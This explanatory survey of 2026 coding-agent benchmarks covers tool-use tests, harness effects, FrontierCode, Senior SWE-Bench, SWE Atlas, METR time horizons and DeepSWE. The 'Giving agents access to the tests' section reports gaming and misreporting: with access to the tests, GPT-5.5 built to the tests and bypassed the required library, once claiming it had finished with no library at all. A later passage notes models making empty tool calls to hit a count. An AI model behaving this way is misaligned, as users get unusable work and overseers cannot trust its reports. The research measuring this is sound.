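In the basic version, the agent calls these functions directly. In the other version, it can also write Python programs that call them. A program can loop through hundreds of songs, while an agent that can't write one has to request each page of results and keep track of them itself. The agent still can't see the database directly, so it has to work out which information it needs.

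Each model attempted every task three times, and the table shows its average success rate.

| Model | Direct calls only | With code | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.79% | 77.61% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.03% | 77.19% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.78% | 81.11% | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.10% | 69.24% | 3.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.32% | 60.99% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 50.88% | 61.92% | 11.0 |
| Hy3 | 50.15% | 64.40% | 14.3 |
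| Seed 2.1 Pro | 47.94% | 53.04% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.62% | 62.54% | 19.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.07% | 46.85% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.47% | 47.68% | 13.2 |

All 11 models improved, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.8 went from third place to first, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from ninth to sixth. Both did nearly all their work through code when they could. The average number of separate tool calls per task fell from about 60 to 16. Code helped most with filtering and collecting large amounts of data, and least with decisions that depended on an exact limit, such as whether a meeting room was large enough.

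Zheng and colleagues say the two versions have the same tasks, but most of the success rates with code correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 284, not 323. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 66.90% of tasks on all three attempts, which is 190 out of 284. If the researchers left out 39 tasks, some of the gains may come from the choice of tasks, though this can't easily explain why some models gained six times as much as others.

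The basic version measures how well a model coordinates a long series of calls without writing code, and the other measures tool use and coding together, so neither ranking is correct in general. A company whose agents can run code would have chosen the wrong model if it had looked only at the basic version.

### Giving agents access to the tests

Agents normally don't see the tests that will grade them. But at work they often have some tests to run, and many harnesses encourage them to keep going until they all pass. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied how this affects the finished product.

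The three Microsoft researchers gave agents a working data table for web pages, written with the framework React, and asked them to rebuild it in another framework, Angular. The result had to be a reusable library, a package of parts that other programmers can build into their own applications. In a browser, 222 tests operated the table and checked that it behaved like the original. The tests ran on a small demo application because a library does nothing until an application uses it.

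Two agents, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, did the job three times under each of three conditions:

- **No access.** The agent couldn't run the tests and had to check its own work.
- **Access with a warning.** The agent could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not their code. Its instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.
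- **Access without the warning.** The instructions left out the warning and some other advice about how to work.

The researchers then examined four parts of each product: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. For each part, they checked whether the demo used the library or had its own copy of the code. Each row of the table below covers three runs, or 12 parts.

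| Condition | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts that bypassed the library, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 |
| No access | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| Access with a warning | Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Access with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 6 |
| Access without the warning | Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| Access without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 10 |

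Without access, both agents delivered real libraries with missing features. With access, nearly every run passed almost all the tests, but GPT-5.5 usually put the working code in the demo and left the library unused or incomplete. In one run it wrote a single file of 1,758 lines with no library at all, then reported that it had finished. The exception, the run that scored 161, helps explain the others, because in that run GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and delivered a real library with gaps, as it had without access.

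To confirm that some libraries were unused, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of them and reran the tests. When they disabled column resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to one of Opus 4.7's libraries made 12 of the 29 fail.

Access to tests wasn't always harmful. With the warning, Opus 4.7 delivered a library that the demo used and that passed every test, which is better than anything it produced without access. But it stopped doing some work that the tests didn't check. It wrote no test files of its own, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without access.

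The experiment covers one task and 18 runs, so it can't show how common the problem is. The researchers also had to build a small application around each library that came without a demo, which makes those scores slightly less comparable. But for this task, a perfect score didn't guarantee that a library was usable. Comparing models by such a score also requires knowing whether the agents could run the tests, since that alone raised Opus 4.7's average from 177 to 222.

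### Same model, different harness

Changing only the harness can change a model's score. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collected the public Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses.

| Harness | Organisation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | ForgeCode | 79.8% |
| Capy | Capy | 75.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | KRAFTON AI | 74.7% |
| TongAgents | Bigai | 71.9% |
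| Droid | Factory | 69.9% |
| Crux | Roam | 66.9% |
| Mux | Coder | 66.5% |
| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench | 62.9% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 58.0% |

The best and worst results are 21.8 points apart, far more than the margins of error, which are about 2 or 3 points. Anthropic's own harness came last. Gorinova and colleagues conclude that people are wrong to treat a published score as a property of the model.

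However, this table isn't a controlled experiment, because the nine entries may differ in more than the harness. Each organisation submitted its own results, and some may have adjusted their harness to suit the benchmark or let the model reason for longer. The researchers also work at Tessl, which has built its own system for coordinating coding agents, so they have a stake in showing that such systems matter. For a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, they cite smaller differences of 4 to 10 points between a standard harness and custom ones.

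A much larger study seems at first sight to point the other way. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division ran 38 models in one simple harness, about 154,000 times in total. They compared their results with 66 previously published scores for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and DeepSWE. They matched 44 of the scores, beat 17 and fell short of five.

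"Matched" means the published score fell within the 95% confidence interval of their own result. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so that interval can reach 4 or 5 points in either direction, and a published score can differ by that much and still count as a match. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench Pro. The public version of that benchmark contains parts of each project's later history, where an agent can find the real fix. Access to that history raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%.

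The harness differed slightly between models. Claude models did better when the instructions suggested a number of tool calls, such as 50 or more. With the same instructions, Gemini and Grok models made empty calls until they reached the number, so the researchers gave them a general request to use tools instead. They also gave GPT models an editing tool in a format that suited them, and for one Grok model they split a combined viewing and editing tool into two. A team that skipped these changes would have recorded lower scores and might have concluded that the models were less capable.

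The two findings are compatible. AI companies presumably publish scores from harnesses that suit their models, and Gupta and colleagues show that one well-made harness with minor adjustments can reproduce most of those scores. This doesn't show that any harness would be good enough, or that a more specialised one couldn't do better. With their harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2 than its published result.

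Scores also depend on the resources a test allows. When researchers removed Terminal-Bench 2's limits on memory and time, scores rose by roughly 5% to 10%.

Even in the same harness, two models can reach the same score in different ways. Gupta and colleagues measured how far an agent's code was from a known correct fix at each step:

distance = 1 − (parts of the fix already in the code / all parts of the fix).

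If a fix has four parts and the agent has written three, its distance from the complete fix is 0.25. If it then deletes one of them, the distance rises to 0.5, and that 0.25 increase counts as backtracking. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's backtracking peaked at about three times Claude's. Backtracking isn't necessarily bad. In one run, Gemini undid a change, discovered a second bug and went on to solve the task.

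Given these results, a small lead like GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.6 points over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 doesn't show which model is better. The two models ran in different harnesses, and changing the harness could easily move either score by more than that. Gorinova and colleagues recommend that every leaderboard entry name the model, the harness version, the computing environment and the task version. They also want each team to submit at least one extra result with something other than the model changed, to show how much that change affects the score.

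## Tests that grade working code and code quality together

METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, but maintainers can't review every patch from every new model. For FrontierCode, maintainers instead write down in advance what they would object to, and software and an LLM judge apply those criteria. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026.

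### How FrontierCode grades a patch

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects built the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each one. The agent gets a description about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

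The benchmark grades six qualities. The patch should solve the problem, break nothing that already works, pass the project's build and formatting checks, include tests that capture the wanted behaviour, leave unrelated code alone, and be readable and in keeping with the project's conventions. Six kinds of check cover them:

| Check | What happens | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Hidden tests run on the patched project | whether the patch solves the problem |
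| Adaptive classical | A language model adjusts the tests or the application code to fit the agent's solution, then the tests run | the same, for open-ended tasks |
| Command | A command runs and must finish without an error | existing behaviour, build and formatting |
| Reverse-classical | The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they must fail | the agent's tests |
| Scope | Software, sometimes with a language model, checks which files changed, by how much and where | whether the patch leaves unrelated code alone |
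| Prompt | An LLM judge compares the patch with a written criterion | readability and conventions |

The adaptive check addresses the overly strict tests that OpenAI's auditors found in SWE-bench Verified. If the agent's function name differs from the one in the reference solution, the language model can change the name in the tests before they run. But a careless adjustment to the application code could repair a faulty patch.

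The reverse check is based on the idea that a useful test for a bug should fail while the bug is present. The check isn't enough on its own, because a test that crashes for an unrelated reason also fails.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a *blocker*, meaning a reason to refuse the patch, or a non-blocker, and gives it a weight. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise,

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

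Suppose a maintainer asks for a time limit on downloads, and two agents each submit a patch:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads stop at the limit | blocker | 40 | met | met |
| Existing tests still pass | blocker | 20 | met | met |
| The agent's test fails on the old code | blocker | 10 | met | not met |
| No unrelated files change | non-blocker | 10 | met | met |
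| The code reuses the project's own timer | non-blocker | 15 | not met | met |
| Names follow the project's style | non-blocker | 5 | met | met |

Patch A scores 85%. Patch B meets criteria worth 90% of the weight, but it scores zero because it fails a blocker. The pass rate for the two patches is 50%, and the average score is 42.5%.

In practice, the score depends mostly on the blockers. Cognition reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 on all 150 tasks, apparently from the first version of the benchmark, so patches that passed scored about 93% on average. Of the 46.2 points Sonnet 5 lost, 42.4 came from patches that failed a blocker and only 3.8 from non-blocking criteria.

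Blockers can concern quality as well as function, so quality may still affect the score significantly. But a single score can't show whether the failed patches didn't work or worked but were badly written, and critics of separate tests care about that distinction.

### Attacking the tasks before use

Errors in a rubric are harder to find than errors in a test, because two working solutions can deserve different scores. Each FrontierCode task goes through several rounds of checking before any model's score counts:

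1. The author reviews every criterion and writes down the reason for it.
2. The author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin tries too. A success exposes a possible false pass.
3. The author writes a correct solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid and would cause false fails.
4. The author writes four distinct solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric separates better work from worse.
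5. An experienced contributor reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher. For a random selection of tasks, researchers also attempt the work themselves.

This process is more thorough than the automatic filtering behind the original SWE-bench. How much it reduces errors is less clear, because Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". Misclassifications include false fails as well as false passes.

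The two versions differ a lot in practice. Datacurve puts SWE-Bench Pro's rate of false passes at 8% and false fails at 25%. On those figures, the first version would mean that FrontierCode accepts about 1.5% of wrong solutions but could still reject a quarter of the right ones.

Neither version shows that the criteria match what other maintainers would decide. Checking this would take an experiment like METR's, in which maintainers who hadn't written the rubric judged the same patches.

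### Scores by version and subset

FrontierCode's first version has three task sets: Extended (all 150 tasks), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Each model attempts every task five times at each reasoning setting, and its published score is the average at its best setting.

| Model, version 1.0 | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
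| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Because the sets overlap, we can estimate the models' scores on the 50 easiest tasks, which are in Extended but not in Main. Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on them and Kimi K2.6 about 79%. It would therefore be misleading to say "Opus 4.8 scores 13.4% on code quality", because that figure covers only tasks selected for difficulty. If Cognition selected those tasks based on how current models had done, the selection partly explains the low scores.

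According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 of the benchmark allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to any run in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on this version's Extended set and 53.3% on Main.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a larger revision, released in October. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

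| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

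The top two models lost less than a fifth of their scores, while Kimi K3 lost 60%. Models with similar scores on version 1.1 had very different scores on 2.0. But version 2.0 has both bigger tasks and stricter criteria, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to code quality.

Comparing FrontierCode with tests that grade only behaviour gives the critics limited support. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results for seven models on several benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 came second on FrontierCode 1.1 Main but sixth on DeepSWE, which could mean that it writes better code than behavioural tests can detect. However, the DeepSWE ranking is unreliable, because the benchmark has only 113 tasks and six of the seven models scored within 7 points of one another. Fable 5.1 also came second on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which doesn't grade code quality either, so its FrontierCode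 result may reflect general ability as much as tidy code.

Cognition runs the test and also sells one of the models it ranks, SWE-2. It keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for other companies to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair. The results for SWE-1.7, Cognition's previous model, could raise suspicion, because it was 31 points behind Kimi K3 on DeepSWE but only 2 points behind on FrontierCode 1.1 Main. Cognition may train its models to do the things it grades, which is a reasonable way to build a product but makes their scores on its test less informative. However, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on version 2.0, which suggests that Cognition didn't design that version to favor its own model.

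### A rejected patch that works

FrontierCode's public example shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a failure. The maintainer of a C++ tool for JSON schemas wants a function called `LOG_WARNING` that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and always prints it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. The agent should use the function for every warning in the code.

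Some warnings run over several lines. Here are the accepted way of handling these and the way that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently chose, with invented messages:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Make a backup first.\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to standard error, which is where `std::cerr` writes. The rejected version still fails a blocker, so it scores zero, the same as a patch that doesn't compile.

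Lu and colleagues object that it relies on `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` being the same channel. If a maintainer later sent warnings to a file, only the first line of each message would go there, and the rest would stay on the screen. This is a real weakness that a careful reviewer would probably point out.

The request may already rule this out, depending on what counts as a warning. If the whole message counts, the maintainer told Opus 4.8 to use the new function for all of it, but the agent didn't. If the instruction covers only the text with the prefix, Opus 4.8 did what the maintainer asked and missed an unstated preference.

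Under the rule in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark may fairly test three things: behaviour that the request states, established practices in the codebase that affect how it functions, and general good practice where no reasonable alternative exists. The rejected patch behaves as the request states, and the function is new, so the project can't have an established way of using it. That leaves good practice, and splitting one message between two channels is hard to defend once someone has noticed it. It is therefore fair to mark the patch down, but giving it no credit at all is much more doubtful, since a programmer could fix it in less than a minute.

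The example is better evidence about what Opus 4.8 anticipates than about what it can write, since a model that can produce the first line of the message can obviously produce the second in the same way. Adding a sentence about multi-line warnings to the request could settle the matter. If Opus 4.8 then passed, it had lacked the convention. This distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to merge a patch without reading it, but a habit that one instruction can correct is a small problem for someone who reviews every patch.

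FrontierCode's standard for a mergeable patch may also be stricter than the projects' own, so some patches that maintainers merged might fail it. In 60% of the tasks in version 1.0 and 80% in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Version 1.0 draws some tasks from several pull requests or from new requests, which would explain part of the difference. But Cognition also reports that its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability.

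### Letting an agent write the tests

Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel AI developed with researchers from Princeton and UW–Madison, deals differently with requests that leave choices open. Its 100 tasks come from 12 projects and read like messages from a colleague. Each asks the agent either to investigate a bug or performance problem or to design and build a feature. Half of the tasks are public and half are private, and current models score similarly on both. If a future model did much better on the public half, that would suggest contamination.

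One task asks the agent to add support for multi-step jobs to Harbor, a program for running AI benchmarks. In the human programmer's solution, Harbor recognises these jobs by a folder called `steps`. An agent could just as sensibly call the folder `phases`, so a test written in advance would fail good solutions unless the request specified the name.

The benchmark uses a second AI agent to get around this. An expert writes a recipe for the test, such as checking that several steps run in order. The second agent reads the submitted code, finds out how it handles steps, and writes a test script to match. An LLM judge reviews the script and can ask for changes. The final script runs without any model. To check the process, Snorkel AI runs it repeatedly on the reference solution, which should always pass, and on an empty one, which should always fail. These are the easiest cases, though, and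 a badly written script would do the most damage on a nearly correct solution.

A separate judge grades what Snorkel AI calls taste, which covers whether the change is small, well designed, tidy, well made and written in the style of the surrounding code. The judge compares the patch with the project's existing practice and with the reference solution, so it shouldn't mark a patch down for lacking long comments if the project doesn't use them. The standard for passing is low, equivalent to any grade better than a D on a scale from A to F.

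In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, solving 29.1% of the tasks with acceptable taste. Grok 4.5 was fifth with 17.2%. For about half of the tasks, no model had produced a full solution, but on most of those at least one agent passed the basic behavioural checks. As with FrontierCode, many of the failed solutions basically worked but weren't acceptable. Taste doesn't account for all of these failures, because the benchmark also has stricter checks of correctness.

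The researchers also gave agents a guided version of each task, with much more information about how to solve it but not the exact solution. Agents solved about 95 of the 100 guided tasks. This is close to the experiment we would need for the `LOG_WARNING` example, and it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out what to build. But the agents may have lacked more than a few conventions, since good guidance also includes some of the design work.

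### Questions, tests and refactoring

FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench both start from a change that someone wants. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) covers the work around such changes. Its 284 tasks come from 18 projects and are divided into three parts. An LLM judge answers yes or no to each item on an expert's rubric.

**Questions about a codebase** make up 124 of the tasks. The agent has to explain how something works, usually after running the program, and its answer must satisfy every item on the rubric. One question asks why replies in an email-forwarding service sometimes reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the service, created two contacts with the same reply address and showed a message going to the wrong person. It failed because it never tried an address that matched no contact, which the rubric also required.

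A developer might have found that answer very useful. The rubrics have 10.5 items on average, and requiring a model to satisfy all of them lowers scores. If a model satisfied each item independently with probability 0.92, it would fully answer 0.92^10.5, or about 42%, of the questions, which is close to GPT-5.4's actual score of 40.8%.

In the 90 test-writing tasks, the agent writes tests for code that lacks them. The new tests must pass on the working code and fail when the grader replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. This is stricter than FrontierCode's reverse check, which requires only a failure on the old code.

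In one task, the stub for a function that processes email always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested only a case in which the correct result was also 0, so its test passed on both the stub and the working function. The reference solution tested cases with visible effects, such as deleting messages from a mailbox. Siegel (2026) reports in *SWE Atlas is Complete* that models that wrote more tests tended to miss the stub more often.

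The rubric also has items on where the tests belong and whether they follow the project's conventions, but these don't affect the score. To pass, the agent must describe its tests accurately, catch the stub and cover the required cases.

In the 70 refactoring tasks, the agent reorganises code without changing what it does, for example by moving duplicated logic into one place. The project's tests must still pass, along with some hidden ones. The rubric also requires that the agent has made the improvement and removed the code it replaced.

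Refactoring gives the clearest comparison between grading for function and grading for quality, because both grades apply to the same solutions. Eight models, all run in the same simple harness, would each have had a pass rate of 60% to 80% with tests alone. Adding the rubric lowered their scores to between 10.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 38.6% (Claude Opus 4.7). Common faults were missing places that needed the same change and leaving old code behind.

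This supports the critics on one point, which is that passing the tests is weak evidence that a refactoring job is finished. An agent that changed nothing would pass all the old tests and could fail only the hidden ones. Bug fixes are different, since at least one test has to go from failing to passing. The gap is therefore probably larger for refactoring than for most other coding work.

The best models overall, each run in its own company's harness, were GPT-5.4, which succeeded on 43.5% of attempts, and Opus 4.7, which succeeded on 41.9%. Each solved 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard, GPT-5.4 would have done so on only about 8%. Moving Opus 4.7 from the simple harness to Claude Code raised its refactoring score from 38.6% to 48.6% but lowered its test-writing score from 43.3% to 38.5%.

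### Which skills the scores cover

Vibe Code Bench asks the agent to build a whole web application and tests whether all the parts work together for a user. Its grader operates the application in a browser without reading the code, so the benchmark tests working code and agentic execution together, but not code quality.

The next table covers the benchmarks that use rubrics, with the same labels as the earlier table of benchmark formats.

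| Benchmark | Code quality | Agentic execution | Tool use | Best score, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | grades | requires | requires | 45.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) |
| Senior SWE-Bench | grades | requires | requires | 29.1%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
| SWE Atlas, questions | ignores | grades, by evidence in the answer | requires | 40.8%, GPT-5.4 (May 2026) |
| SWE Atlas, test writing | grades the tests' coverage | requires | requires | 44.4%, GPT-5.4 (May 2026) |
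| SWE Atlas, refactoring | grades | requires | requires | 48.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) |

The scores aren't comparable, because FrontierCode gives partial credit to solutions that pass the blockers and the others don't give partial credit. Several are also out of date. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 and Fable 5 have appeared since the spring and summer, and Anthropic has published a FrontierCode 2.0 result for Fable 5.2, which came out after Cognition's October table.

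None of these benchmarks gives credit for good tool use, though FrontierCode's rule against looking up solutions does punish one kind of misuse.

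## Long-horizon tests

FrontierCode makes a test more demanding by grading a patch on more criteria, but a test can also be made more demanding by making the task longer. A *long-horizon task* takes many dependent steps, or hours or days of skilled human work. Such tasks seem like a natural way to test several skills at once, because an agent has to keep exploring, writing code, running tools and checking its earlier work until the end.

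### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. It will complete a five-step task about 95% of the time (0.99^5) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs four in five of its errors. A step does lasting damage only if the agent makes an error (1%) and misses it (20%), which happens 0.2% of the time. The agent then completes 100 steps with probability 0.998^100, or 82%. For an error rate ε, a repaired share r and n steps,

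chance of success = (1 − ε × (1 − r))^n.

On a five-step task, the agent that repairs its errors scores 99% and the agent that doesn't repair them scores 95%, a difference that a small benchmark could easily miss. On a 100-step task, they score 82% and 37%. A long task can therefore expose an agent's weakness at catching errors when a short task would not.

These assumptions rarely all hold. Error rates differ between tasks. If an agent's error rate per step is 0.1% on half of the tasks and 1.9% on the other half, the average is still 1%, but without repairs it completes 53% of the 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% it would complete with a 1% error rate on every task. The repair rate also varies, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem will probably misjudge its own repair too. An early design choice can make every later step harder. Many errors are harmless even if nobody fixes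 them.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure because it depends on the model and the harness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half of the time. The time horizon is not the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

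The measurement has three stages:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's figure instead, for example because too few people succeeded.
2. **Run the agent.** It attempts every task several times. The tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
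3. **Fit a curve.** For a task that takes a person time t, METR assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β), and finds the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

A long-horizon task has to be one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would be a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

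The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's task times also come from people who are new to each project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster.

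### Measuring past the longest task

Early in 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to estimate the length at which the model fails half the time, and it was running out of such tasks. None of its tasks took more than 30 hours. In May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

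A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon substantially. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. The human times are noisy too. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

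METR's November 2026 measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use some new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months.

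The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the earlier analysis, treating the human times in different ways. If the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

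A longer task isn't always harder. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If SWE-bench tasks follow the same pattern, the drop in GPT-5's time horizon from 39 minutes to 2 when maintainers graded its patches represents a smaller difference in ability than it seems to.

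### Does failure strike at a constant rate?

The simplest account of long tasks is that an agent has the same chance of ruining the work in every hour of it, measured in human time. If the failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of completing a t-hour task is e^(−λt). Setting this to 50% and then to 80% gives

50% horizon = ln 2 / λ  and  80% horizon = ln 1.25 / λ,

so the 80% horizon should be ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or about a third.

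The table compares that prediction with METR's estimates. The figures for GPT-5 and o3 are those that tdo (2025) gives in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 4 hours | just over 1 hour |

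The real ratios are about 0.22, 0.18 and 0.1. Success falls off more gradually than it would with a constant failure rate, so the models are less reliable on short tasks than their 50% horizons suggest.

Part of the explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent's failure rate is ten times as high on half of the tasks as on the other half, the ratio drops from 0.32 to about 0.24, even if that rate stays constant within each task.

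Another part comes from the curve fitting, because a few failures on very easy tasks make METR's curve shallow. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change only added successes. The 80% horizon was then nearly a quarter of the 50% horizon. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Given these distortions, the data aren't enough to determine whether a constant failure rate is wrong for individual tasks. But for anyone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five, Opus 4.6's relevant time horizon was between one and a few hours rather than 12.

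### DeepSWE and FrontierSWE

Datacurve built DeepSWE to test larger code changes than SWE-Bench Pro does. DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, by Datacurve's count. Programmers wrote the 113 tasks from scratch for real open-source projects in five languages. They never submitted the solutions to those projects, so a model can't have learned them from the projects' histories. The agent works without internet access, and the tests don't require a particular implementation.

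Every entry on the official leaderboard uses the same plain harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts each task four times. According to Epoch AI, running out of time or overflowing the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) counts as a failure, but a fault in the test setup doesn't. The scores therefore depend partly on whether a model stays within those limits.

A copy of the June 2026 leaderboard in theanonymousone's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 first with 70% (±4 points) and GPT-5.5 second with 67% (±6 points). Fable 5 averaged 88 steps per task. If every step were equally likely to go wrong and a single unrepaired error caused each failure, a 70% score would mean that Fable 5 made such an error about once every 250 steps.

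Scores have risen since. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which combines Datacurve's results with those reported by companies, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash in ninth place, with 73.8% of tasks solved. With ninth place already this high, the test will soon be less useful for distinguishing the leading models.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) found that running time and cost varied tenfold between agents in the May results, but neither was strongly linked to the pass rate. A long run may mean that an agent is persisting with a hard problem or that it is stuck.

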